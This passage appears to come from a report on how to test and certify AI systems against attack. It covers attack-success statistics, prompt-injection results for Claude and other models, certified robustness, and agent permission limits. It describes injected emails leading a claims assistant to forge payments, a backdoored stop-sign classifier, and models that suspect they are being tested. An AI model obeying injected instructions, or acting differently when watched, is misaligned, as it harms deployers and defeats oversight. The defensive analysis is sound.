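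The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, failed all 200 times in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A buyer can't calculate the risk of repeated attacks from a one-attempt figure, or apply a figure from one kind of task to another, so testers have to measure repeated attacks in each kind of task.

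Trials in a test often depend on each other too, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

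### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound describes one system, but a buyer often wants to know whether a system is acceptable or not. Kaur treats a test as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses. Let b be the success rate of attacks on a bad system and g the lower rate on a good one. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − b)^n for the bad system and (1 − g)^n for the good one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

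R = ((1 − b) / (1 − g))^n

The new odds that the system is bad are the earlier odds multiplied by R. An R of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and an R of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Now suppose a bad system has a failure rate of 0.1% and a good one has a rate of 0.05%. The bad system passes 520 trials without a failure 59.4% of the time and the good one 77.1% of the time, so R is 0.77. After a run with no failures, someone who began with a 50% chance that the system was bad should lower it only to 44%. A buyer who saw the system advertised with "520 attacks, no successes" would learn almost nothing about which of the two was on sale.

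The same ratio gives the number of trials a test needs. Choose a target T for R, such as 0.1. The test must make ((1 − b) / (1 − g))^n no larger than T, and taking logarithms gives n × ln((1 − b) / (1 − g)) ≤ ln T. The logarithm on the left is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln T / ln((1 − b) / (1 − g))

When both rates are small, this is close to −ln T / (b − g). For T = 0.1 and a gap of 0.0005 between the rates, that is 2.30 / 0.0005, or about 4,600 trials.

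| Bad and good rates | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A buyer can set the target by comparing the damage each kind of mistake would do. If releasing a bad system would do 100 times as much damage as needlessly delaying a good one, release makes sense only once the odds of a bad system have fallen to one in 100. If the odds start even, the last column of the table applies.

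Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. When failures are common, a clean result is powerful evidence. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials cut the odds nearly fourteenfold. Even one success in 520 would then count in the system's favour, because a bad system would average about five successes and a good one between two and three. (It would still refute a vendor who had claimed that the attack was impossible.)

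The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that one fixed rule defines success. It also needs two rates chosen in advance, and the result depends heavily on them. The figure of 0.77 looks so poor partly because the two rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, are close together. The same 520 trials would almost rule out a 1% rate, because a system with that rate would get through them without a successful attack only about once in 200 tests.

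The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released in November, more often suspected that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This warning concerns tests of the model's own conduct, but it applies equally to attack testing.

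### Why a high success rate can be poor evidence

The formula also works for skilled testers who adapt, if b and g are the chances that their whole campaign breaks a bad system and a good one, respectively. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. If the team fails to break a system, R is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. That failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials from a fixed list for which b is 0.1% and g is 0.05%.

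A second team breaks 90% of bad systems but also 85% of good ones. When it fails to break a system, R is 0.67, and five failed campaigns by this team are weaker evidence than one by the more discriminating first team. If a team broke 90% of both kinds, its failures would provide no evidence. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of good systems the testers can break, as well as what share of bad ones.

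Testers can measure that share by attacking a control system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build suitable models for this but almost never publish the results. The rate for good systems is harder to establish, because somebody has to decide which systems are good before testing them. If testers can only put an upper limit on that rate, they can use the limit. This is cautious because it makes their evidence look weaker than it is.

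The success rate also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose testers run 20 separate campaigns against the claims assistant, each of 100 emails, and three of the campaigns obtain one forged payment each. The success rate is then 0.15% per email (3 in 2,000) but 15% per campaign (3 in 20). Testers write each email after seeing what happened to the last, so the emails within a campaign are not independent, and the campaign is the right unit. The rate per campaign is also closer to what the insurer wants to know, how likely a determined attacker is to get paid.

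### When two success rates can be compared

Buyers and journalists use attack success rates mainly to rank models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. A doctor would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is common in tests of AI models.

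One published study reported that a new jailbreak technique succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request with the new technique and counted a success if any was harmful, but they collected only one response per request with the older technique. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time, so the comparison didn't show which technique was better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two versions of the model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in most settings, which indicates that most of the apparent gain came from collecting many responses per request.

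Scoring errors can distort a comparison even when both tests allow the same number of attempts. Many tests use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, for a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of the real successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, for a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks weaker only because the judge makes different errors on it.

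Testers who score an agent by its actions, as the insurer does, often don't need a judge, because they can see from a log where the money went. They still have to decide what counts as a successful attack, for example whether to include a payment that staff later stopped.

### Figures for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the most detailed recent figures. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. This one reports results from several prompt-injection tests, most of them run with Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, another Anthropic model, without the protections Anthropic adds specifically against prompt injection.

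| Test | Attempts | What the attacker had | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | A fixed set of attacks that had worked on several other models | 1.0% chance of a success | 4.8% |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 per scenario | Training on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
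| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 per scenario | Longer and more varied training on the same scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 per scenario | Attacks optimised on the 14 test scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 per scenario | Attacks developed against an older model | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 |

A buyer could not tell from any single row which model is safer. Fable 5.1 does better on the benchmark and against the stronger attacker in coding, but worse against the older attacker. The stronger attacker broke nearly every scenario on both models, so the share of successful attempts distinguishes the models better than the number of broken scenarios. When the models operate a computer, fewer attempts succeed against Fable 5.1 (two, compared with five for the other model), but they are spread over more scenarios.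 Anthropic regards the difference in successful attempts as noise.

Rankings of other models are just as unstable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models in adaptive tests but remained weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

A result reported under one model's name can also mislead, because another model may have given some of the answers. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune.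 Customers get both models and the filter, so the combined figure is the relevant one, but it could change whenever Anthropic changes the filter or the substitute model.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, based on results that include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The attacks come from public competitions in which people try to break particular models. Those models tend to do worse on the benchmark because people wrote the attacks for them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors did not target. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore covers only attacks written for other models.

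In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Results differ widely between developers. In Anthropic's September card, the strongest model from another company had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts on the benchmark, and most had between 24% and 53%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports newer results from Gray Swan's public tracker. Two of Google's newest models, both Gemini 4, had the lowest rates there, 2.3% and 2.5% across 15 attacks, with Claude models close behind. An open model from Nvidia had the highest rate, 94.3%.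 Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, so they are a useful check on developers' own reports.

OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's figures for 15 attempts. They also don't measure the probability of a real breach, which depends on what the model can do and who attacks it.

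Extra protections reduce the rates considerably. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, software that checks incoming text for hidden instructions lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browsing test, adding a second check on the model's actions lowered the rate to zero across 110 scenarios. After a July test also found a rate of zero, across 129 scenarios, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be over for browsers. But even if those 129 scenarios were independent and typical of real browsing, up to 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable, and an attacker who studied the protections might succeed more often than that.

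Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, since a real attacker doesn't know the target system in advance and risks detection with each attempt. That is fair for the stranger who emails the insurer and never learns what happened, but less so for the dishonest policyholder, who knows how the insurer handles claims and can see whether the money arrives.

### What a test report has to state

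Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's September card does better in places. For example, it reports two successes in 2,800 attempts, and it describes the attackers well enough for a reader to judge what the figures mean. The table lists the minimum a reader needs, with invented entries for the insurer's 20 campaigns.

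| What to state | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| The exact system | The model version in use on 3 March, with the email filter on and a daily payment cap of 5,000 euros; no substitute model |
| What the attackers knew | Two outside testers who had read the filter's design and saw every reply, but had no access to the model's weights |
| How much they could try | 20 separate campaigns of 100 emails, each starting afresh |
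| What counted as success | A payment to an account not on the policy, confirmed in the payment log |
| The result, as counts | 3 of 20 campaigns, or 15%, with a 95% upper bound of 34% |
| A control | The same testers succeeded in 9 of 10 campaigns against a copy without the filter |
| What they left out | Instructions hidden in attached images or existing customer files |

The insurer should settle most of these entries before testing starts. Otherwise it could stop counting at a convenient moment, or decide after a bad result that a particular payment didn't count as a success. It also needs to record how the attempts relate to each other. In an older Anthropic report, four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't work out the rate per response from these figures, even though responses are what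 users receive.

How far a test result applies depends partly on what the testers left out. Kaur compared two popular lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found little resemblance. This is unsurprising because most users aren't attackers, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the lists with. Testers can partly make up for this by holding back some kinds of attack during development and reporting separately how the system performs against them.

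For very rare failures, testers may have to report that no practical amount of testing would be enough. Suppose a hospital will accept a dangerous output at most once in 100,000 attempts. To keep the chance of passing a system that fails that often below 5%, it would need almost 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Anyone who reports such a low rate has to name the other evidence they rely on, such as hard limits on what the system can do or, where one exists, a mathematical proof that covers untested inputs.

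## Can resistance to attack be guaranteed instead of tested?

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including ones an adaptive attacker has yet to think of. In machine learning, such a proof usually establishes certified robustness, which means that no change of up to a stated size to a given input alters the model's answer.

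The linear model with 1,000 brightness values, which accepted an image with a score of +0.15, is a simple case. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, so changing each value by at most 0.01 would lower the score by at most 0.1. We can therefore be certain, without trying any attacks, that the model will still accept this image if every value changes by less than 0.015.

This guarantee applies to one image. Another image with a score of +0.02 would be safe only from changes smaller than 0.002. The guarantee also means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and would provably still label correctly after any change within the stated size.

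### Randomized smoothing

A deep neural network is not a simple sum, so its guarantee takes more work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for a method that works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
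2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound on p, the probability that the classifier gives this answer to a noisy copy.
4. If the bound is above one half, calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

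Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.99, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst case is a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, between "stop sign" and the other answers. The share of votes for "stop sign" then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At a distance of 1 the share is still 63%, and it reaches 50% only at 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the votes alone.

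Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph this way on a graphics card of the time. For everyday use they ran only 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, and the system declined to answer if the vote was too close. It declined for 12% of ordinary images, and they warn that an attacker could make it decline far more often, even with changes slightly smaller than the radius. For a car approaching a stop sign, no answer may be almost as dangerous as a wrong one.

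### What a radius of 1.16 covers

The radius is a limit on distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee therefore covers changes of up to 1.16 / 388, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one brightness level, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

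| Change to the photograph | Distance | Within 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.0029 | 1.13 | Yes |
| Five values by 0.5 | 1.12 | Yes |
| A slight rotation that changes 1% of the values by 0.3 | 11.6 | No |
| The whole picture brighter by ten levels | 15.2 | No |
| A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value under it by 0.5 | 43.3 | No |

A person would still recognise the stop sign in every row. The distance measures how much the numbers change, which has little to do with how much the picture's meaning changes. A classifier may well cope with a rotated sign, but the radius is no evidence that it will. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a move in attacks from small numerical changes to changes of meaning and physical objects, so the best-understood guarantee covers a shrinking part of the problem.

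It is hard even to define a small change to text. Replacing "approve" with "reject" changes one word but reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. An email's author can also write anything, so there is no original email to measure changes from.

Researchers can also prove resistance to other kinds of change that can be described mathematically, but the proofs often cover only tiny ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about camera movement, with examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and one four-thousandth of a degree. Another task covers reworded sentences. Its designers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A tool then proves that a small classifier gives the same answer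 everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording that lands outside the box.

### Exact verification

Randomized smoothing relies on statistics about the classifier's outputs, whereas exact verification examines the network's weights. An exact verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a rule for the output. Given enough time, it always either proves that the rule holds throughout the range or finds an input that breaks it. Faster, conservative methods sometimes fail to prove a rule that is true.

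Proving that a network resists attack is difficult because the tool may have to check so many cases. In a common design, each unit of the network passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The tool calculates the range of values that can reach each unit. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the tool may have to examine both possibilities, so 40 such units give up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. The best tools calculate bounds that rule out large groups of combinations at once.

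These tools now work well on small networks. One set of questions in the yearly competition covers 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. Verifying them originally took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered about 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

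A task's difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on the network's size. One task uses an image network with 138 million weights, but in some of its questions only a single pixel can change. The task on transformers' resistance to small changes uses two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and the leading language models have many billions of weights.

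The verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the competition's fourth-placed tool, one from the winner and none from the runner-up, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts may miss errors, because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although a running network rounds its numbers. To catch faulty tools, one benchmark hides rule-breaking inputs where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. Talluri notes that it revealed bugs in three established tools. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that other software can check.

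### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

Developers can also build a network so that a guarantee takes little extra computation. They limit its Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance in the input. If the constant is K and the top answer's score leads the next by a margin m, the answer stays the same for any input within a distance of about m / K. The exact formula depends on how the developer measures the margin.

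Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to 1. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), such a network needs to run only once to produce both an answer and its guarantee. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to between one and two billion weights.

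The table gives leading results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The first two rows come from exact verification and the others from Lipschitz networks. A limit on each value and a limit on total distance are different guarantees, so the two groups cannot be compared directly.

| Source | Images | Changes covered | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
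|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Two levels in 255 for each value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Eight levels for each value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total distance of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

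Progress since 2025 has been modest. The best Lipschitz network of that year had a certified accuracy of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.14. At a distance of 1, the 2026 network still falls well short of the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, which had 37% certified accuracy and 57% accuracy on unaltered images. They tested it on a sample of 500 images, ran the classifier about 100,000 times on each, and accepted a 0.1% chance that any given guarantee was wrong.

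For difficult tasks, getting a guarantee means losing a lot of accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers label about nine in ten ImageNet photographs correctly, so a developer who switched to the network with 57% accuracy would add more than 300 errors per 1,000 photographs, even if nobody attacked. In return, the developer would get a guarantee against mostly invisible changes for 41% of the photographs. The trade-off is better for simple tasks, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

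Some results remain unknown even after a long calculation. The organisers gave the winning tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, and it ran out of time on 5% of them. For a wider version of the network in the table's first row, it ran out of time on 14% of questions. The wider network's certified accuracy was 60.3%, but it could resist such changes on as many as 74.6% of images, so we can't tell which of the two networks is more robust.

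### Guarantees from the software around the model

For the claims assistant, the insurer can prove a limit on the size of each payment by analysing the software that carries out the model's requests. If the only route to the bank is a payment function that refuses any amount above 500 euros, no output of the model can produce a larger payment. Because this is true of every output, it holds however an attacker words an email, and even if the attacker poisoned the model during training.

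Blocking attachments is not enough to protect the files, because a hijacked model can copy a file's text into its reply. The insurer could make the software give the model only the file of the customer who wrote, and send replies only to the address on that customer's policy. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the assistant opens that customer's file, but the reply goes to the customer.

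These proofs depend on assumptions that somebody has to check. If the assistant can also reach the bank by a second route, perhaps an old refund tool, the first proof is irrelevant. Simultaneous requests can also break the daily cap. Suppose the assistant has paid out 4,800 euros of its 5,000 limit and requests two payments of 200 at the same moment. If the software checks both before it records either, both go through and the total reaches 5,200. Engineers know how to prevent such mistakes, and they can prove that a short piece of code is free of them far more easily than they can prove anything about a large neural network.

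The two caps limit the damage from an attack but do not prevent it. They guarantee only that the insurer will lose no more than 5,000 euros a day through the assistant.

### An agent design with a proved guarantee

Fixed limits cannot distinguish a genuine payment of 320 euros from a forged one. Some researchers therefore design agents that track where each piece of information came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) presents a programming language for this purpose. Every value carries a label recording its source, and anything the program calculates from it inherits the label. The program can also handle untrusted text in a separate conversation with the model, so the text never reaches the conversation that directs the work.

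In the claims assistant, the amount on a roofer's bill would be labelled "outsider" and the bank account on the policy would be labelled "insurer". The insurer could then forbid payments to any account labelled "outsider". If an email caused the model to attempt a payment to a different account, that account number would carry the "outsider" label, and the software would block the payment without having to recognise the email as an attack.

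Garby supplies machine-checked proofs that the labels work as intended. The proofs apply to the program that actually runs the agent, which matters because, according to Garby, tracking labels is easy to get wrong where the program interacts with the outside world. In a test on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks do not contradict the proofs if they did harm that the proved rules did not forbid.

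Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. Garby compared the design with CaMeL, a leading rival that also separates trusted from untrusted text. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Garby's agent, with its protection always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with the checks off. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many fewer tasks either design completes than an agent with no protection. Unprotected agents also complete fewer tasks under attack. Talluri reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks normally but only 45% under attack.

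Strict rules block legitimate work, as the claims assistant shows. The decision to pay a claim depends on what the customer wrote, so it also carries the "outsider" label. A rule that no outsider may influence a payment would therefore prevent every claim from being paid. The insurer has to relax the rule, for example by letting outsiders influence the amount but not the account, and Garby warns that such exceptions are hard to audit.

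The design does not prevent several harms. A label records where a bill came from, not whether it is genuine, so a dishonest policyholder can still claim for hail that never fell. An injected instruction can make the assistant summarise a claim falsely, and an employee who trusts the summary may approve a large payment. If an agent remembers earlier work, text it stores can cause harm days later. *SPA* (2026) extends the labels to stored information and reports that strong enforcement again makes the agent less useful.

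### Which claims could rest on proof today

A standard could accept proof for some claims about a deployed system but not for others.

| Claim | Could it rest on proof? | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No output of the model can cause a payment above 500 euros | Yes | Whether another route to the bank exists |
| An outsider's text never determines which account gets paid | Yes, with a design like Garby's | Whether the rules and their exceptions suit the business |
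| A small network with few inputs obeys a stated rule throughout a range | Yes | Whether the rule is the right one and the verification tool is sound |
| An image classifier keeps its answer under tiny numerical changes | For some images, at a cost in accuracy | Stickers, rotation, lighting |
| An image classifier resists any physical alteration | No | Everything beyond the changes that testers tried |
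| A language model never obeys an injected instruction | No | Everything beyond the attacks that testers tried |

None of the proofs about networks show that the training data was clean. They cover only the finished weights, so a poisoned classifier can have a large certified radius around a wrong answer. A sticker triggered the backdoor that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs, and it changes the image by far more than any radius in the table of results.

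A standard should not require certified robustness of every image classifier. A hospital could end up with a less accurate model, protected against changes that an attacker would not need to make because a printed sticker or a badly lit scan would work instead. The requirement makes more sense for a small network with a few numerical inputs, where exact verification works and the certified range of inputs can cover everything the system will receive in use.

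A standard can reasonably demand proof of permission limits for almost any agent that can spend money or open files. The proof concerns ordinary software, and the deployer can supply it without access to the model's weights. It also remains valid when the developer replaces the model, unlike an attack success rate measured on the old model.

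## What evidence should a standard demand?

An insurer can prove that its payment software rejects any amount above 500 euros, but it can only test whether a language model ignores instructions in an email. A standard therefore has to accept several kinds of evidence and specify how much of each is enough. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a preview of a European technical report, lists products, processes, organisations and claims among the things an assessor can check. The choice among these matters because a firm with excellent procedures can still run a model that follows instructions in malicious emails.

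A standard could require evidence of process, a minimum numerical score, resistance to an attacker of stated strength, or an assurance case, which is a written argument linking a claim to its evidence and assumptions.

### Evidence of process

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts an assessor's checks into controls, which concern how a firm works, and tests, which concern how its system behaves. ETSI's EN 304 223 relies mostly on controls, such as threat assessments, recovery plans and records of where data came from. Controls suit almost any kind of model, and an assessor can check most of them from documents.

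They are also the best evidence of how a firm will react to something new. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that an examination of an opaque or continuously learning system is inconclusive unless it also covers the organisation behind it, because the system may later change or behave in ways its maker did not expect.

But controls cannot show that a defence works. Buscemi and colleagues list only one technical-robustness check for resistance to attacks, which is to examine whether the firm conducts adversarial testing. They classify this check as a test, but a firm could satisfy it with a report showing that every attack succeeded. A standard should require process evidence from every firm, but that evidence should never be enough on its own.

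### Numeric pass marks

Makers of face and fingerprint readers have long had to measure how well their devices resist deliberate deception with photographs, masks or silicone copies of fingers. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test whether a device detects such fakes. Testers group the fakes by how they were made and report the share of each group that the device accepted as genuine. They also report the share of genuine people it rejected, because a device that rejected everyone would accept no fakes.

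An average can hide a weakness that separate figures for each kind of attack would show. Suppose testers try five kinds of injected instruction on the claims assistant, 100 times each, and succeed 0, 1, 0, 2 and 27 times. The average attack success rate is 6%, but an attacker will use the kind that works 27% of the time. A pass mark of 10% should therefore apply to the most successful kind.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so schemes that measure how often biometric readers accept fakes have to set their own. Google sorts the readers on Android phones into three classes. Apps can use a reader to unlock cryptographic keys if it accepts no more than about 7% of fakes. A reader that accepts more than 20% may unlock the phone, but apps cannot rely on it. A standard for agents could likewise set different limits for different tasks, letting an agent with a high attack success rate draft replies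 but not send money.

The figures do not apply to language models. A phone requires a PIN after a few failed attempts, so a thief might get five tries. If each has a 7% chance of success and the tries are independent, the thief gets in 30% of the time. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who can send 100 emails succeeds 99.9% of the time. A silicone finger takes hours to make and works against one victim, whereas an attacker can send a sentence that fools a language model to every firm using that model.

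Biometric testing also shows how much the laboratory's rules matter. Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* reports that firms that verify people's identities remotely under EU rules have until the end of 2026 to have an accredited laboratory test their resistance to fakes. Kévin Carta, who directs one such laboratory, said that ETSI chose ISO/IEC 19989-3 over ISO/IEC 30107-3 because the latter leaves key evaluation rules to individual laboratories. If laboratories choose their own rules, a firm can pick a laboratory whose test is easy to pass.

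The same firms need a separate test for attackers who bypass the camera and feed a false video straight into the software. A system may detect a deepfake shown to the camera on a screen but accept the same deepfake when it is fed in directly. Similarly, testing a claims assistant against instructions in the body of an email does not show how it handles instructions in attached bills.

### An attacker of stated strength

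Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates attacks by how much effort they take. Governments and banks rely on it for the chips in passports and payment cards. An evaluator who finds a way to attack a product scores the effort by adding up points for five factors. The table shows some of the point values from the scheme's general method.

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | In between | Hardest |
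|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Two weeks: 2; one month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Skill | Layperson: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; made to order: 7 | Several kinds made to order: 9 |

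If every workable attack scores at least 10, the product resists attackers of "basic" strength. The thresholds for the higher levels are 14, 20 and 25.

Suppose a proficient tester has read the restricted design documents for the insurer's email filter and obtains a forged payment after two weeks. The attack scores 2 for time, 3 for expertise and 3 for knowledge of the design, a total of 8. Access and equipment add nothing, because anyone can email the insurer from an ordinary computer. The assistant therefore fails to reach the lowest level. If the easiest attack had taken an expert with the same documents a month, it would have scored 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, and the assistant would have resisted basic attackers.

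A standard for models could usefully adopt this way of stating results. A buyer learns far more from "resists an expert with a month and the design documents" than from "withstands adversarial attacks", and two laboratories can argue openly about the points.

The points need adjusting, though. Once somebody posts a working email online, a layperson can copy it in minutes, and the score falls from 13 to 0. Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, and model evaluators should do the same. Automated attackers, like those Anthropic uses in its own tests, may also replace much of the human time and skill on which the points are based.

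The scheme's strict rule is a bigger obstacle. A single workable attack below the required score fails a product, so hardly any language model would pass. A standard for models has to set a maximum success rate for attackers of a given strength, for example that experts with one month each succeed in no more than 5% of campaigns. The strict rule is still appropriate for limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the cap on payments.

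### Tests on a working business

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial firms, which the authorities select mainly for their size and importance, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, and only a few employees know about the test. The authority supervises the test and confirms that it followed the rules. Afterwards, the firm must produce a plan to fix what the testers found, but it does not receive a pass or fail result.

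Unlike a model's attack success rate, this kind of test shows whether anyone notices the attack, how long they take and whether they can stop it. That bears on the duties to detect and respond in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. A test on a live business could also find a missing check in the software around a model, like the one that let strangers take over Instagram accounts.

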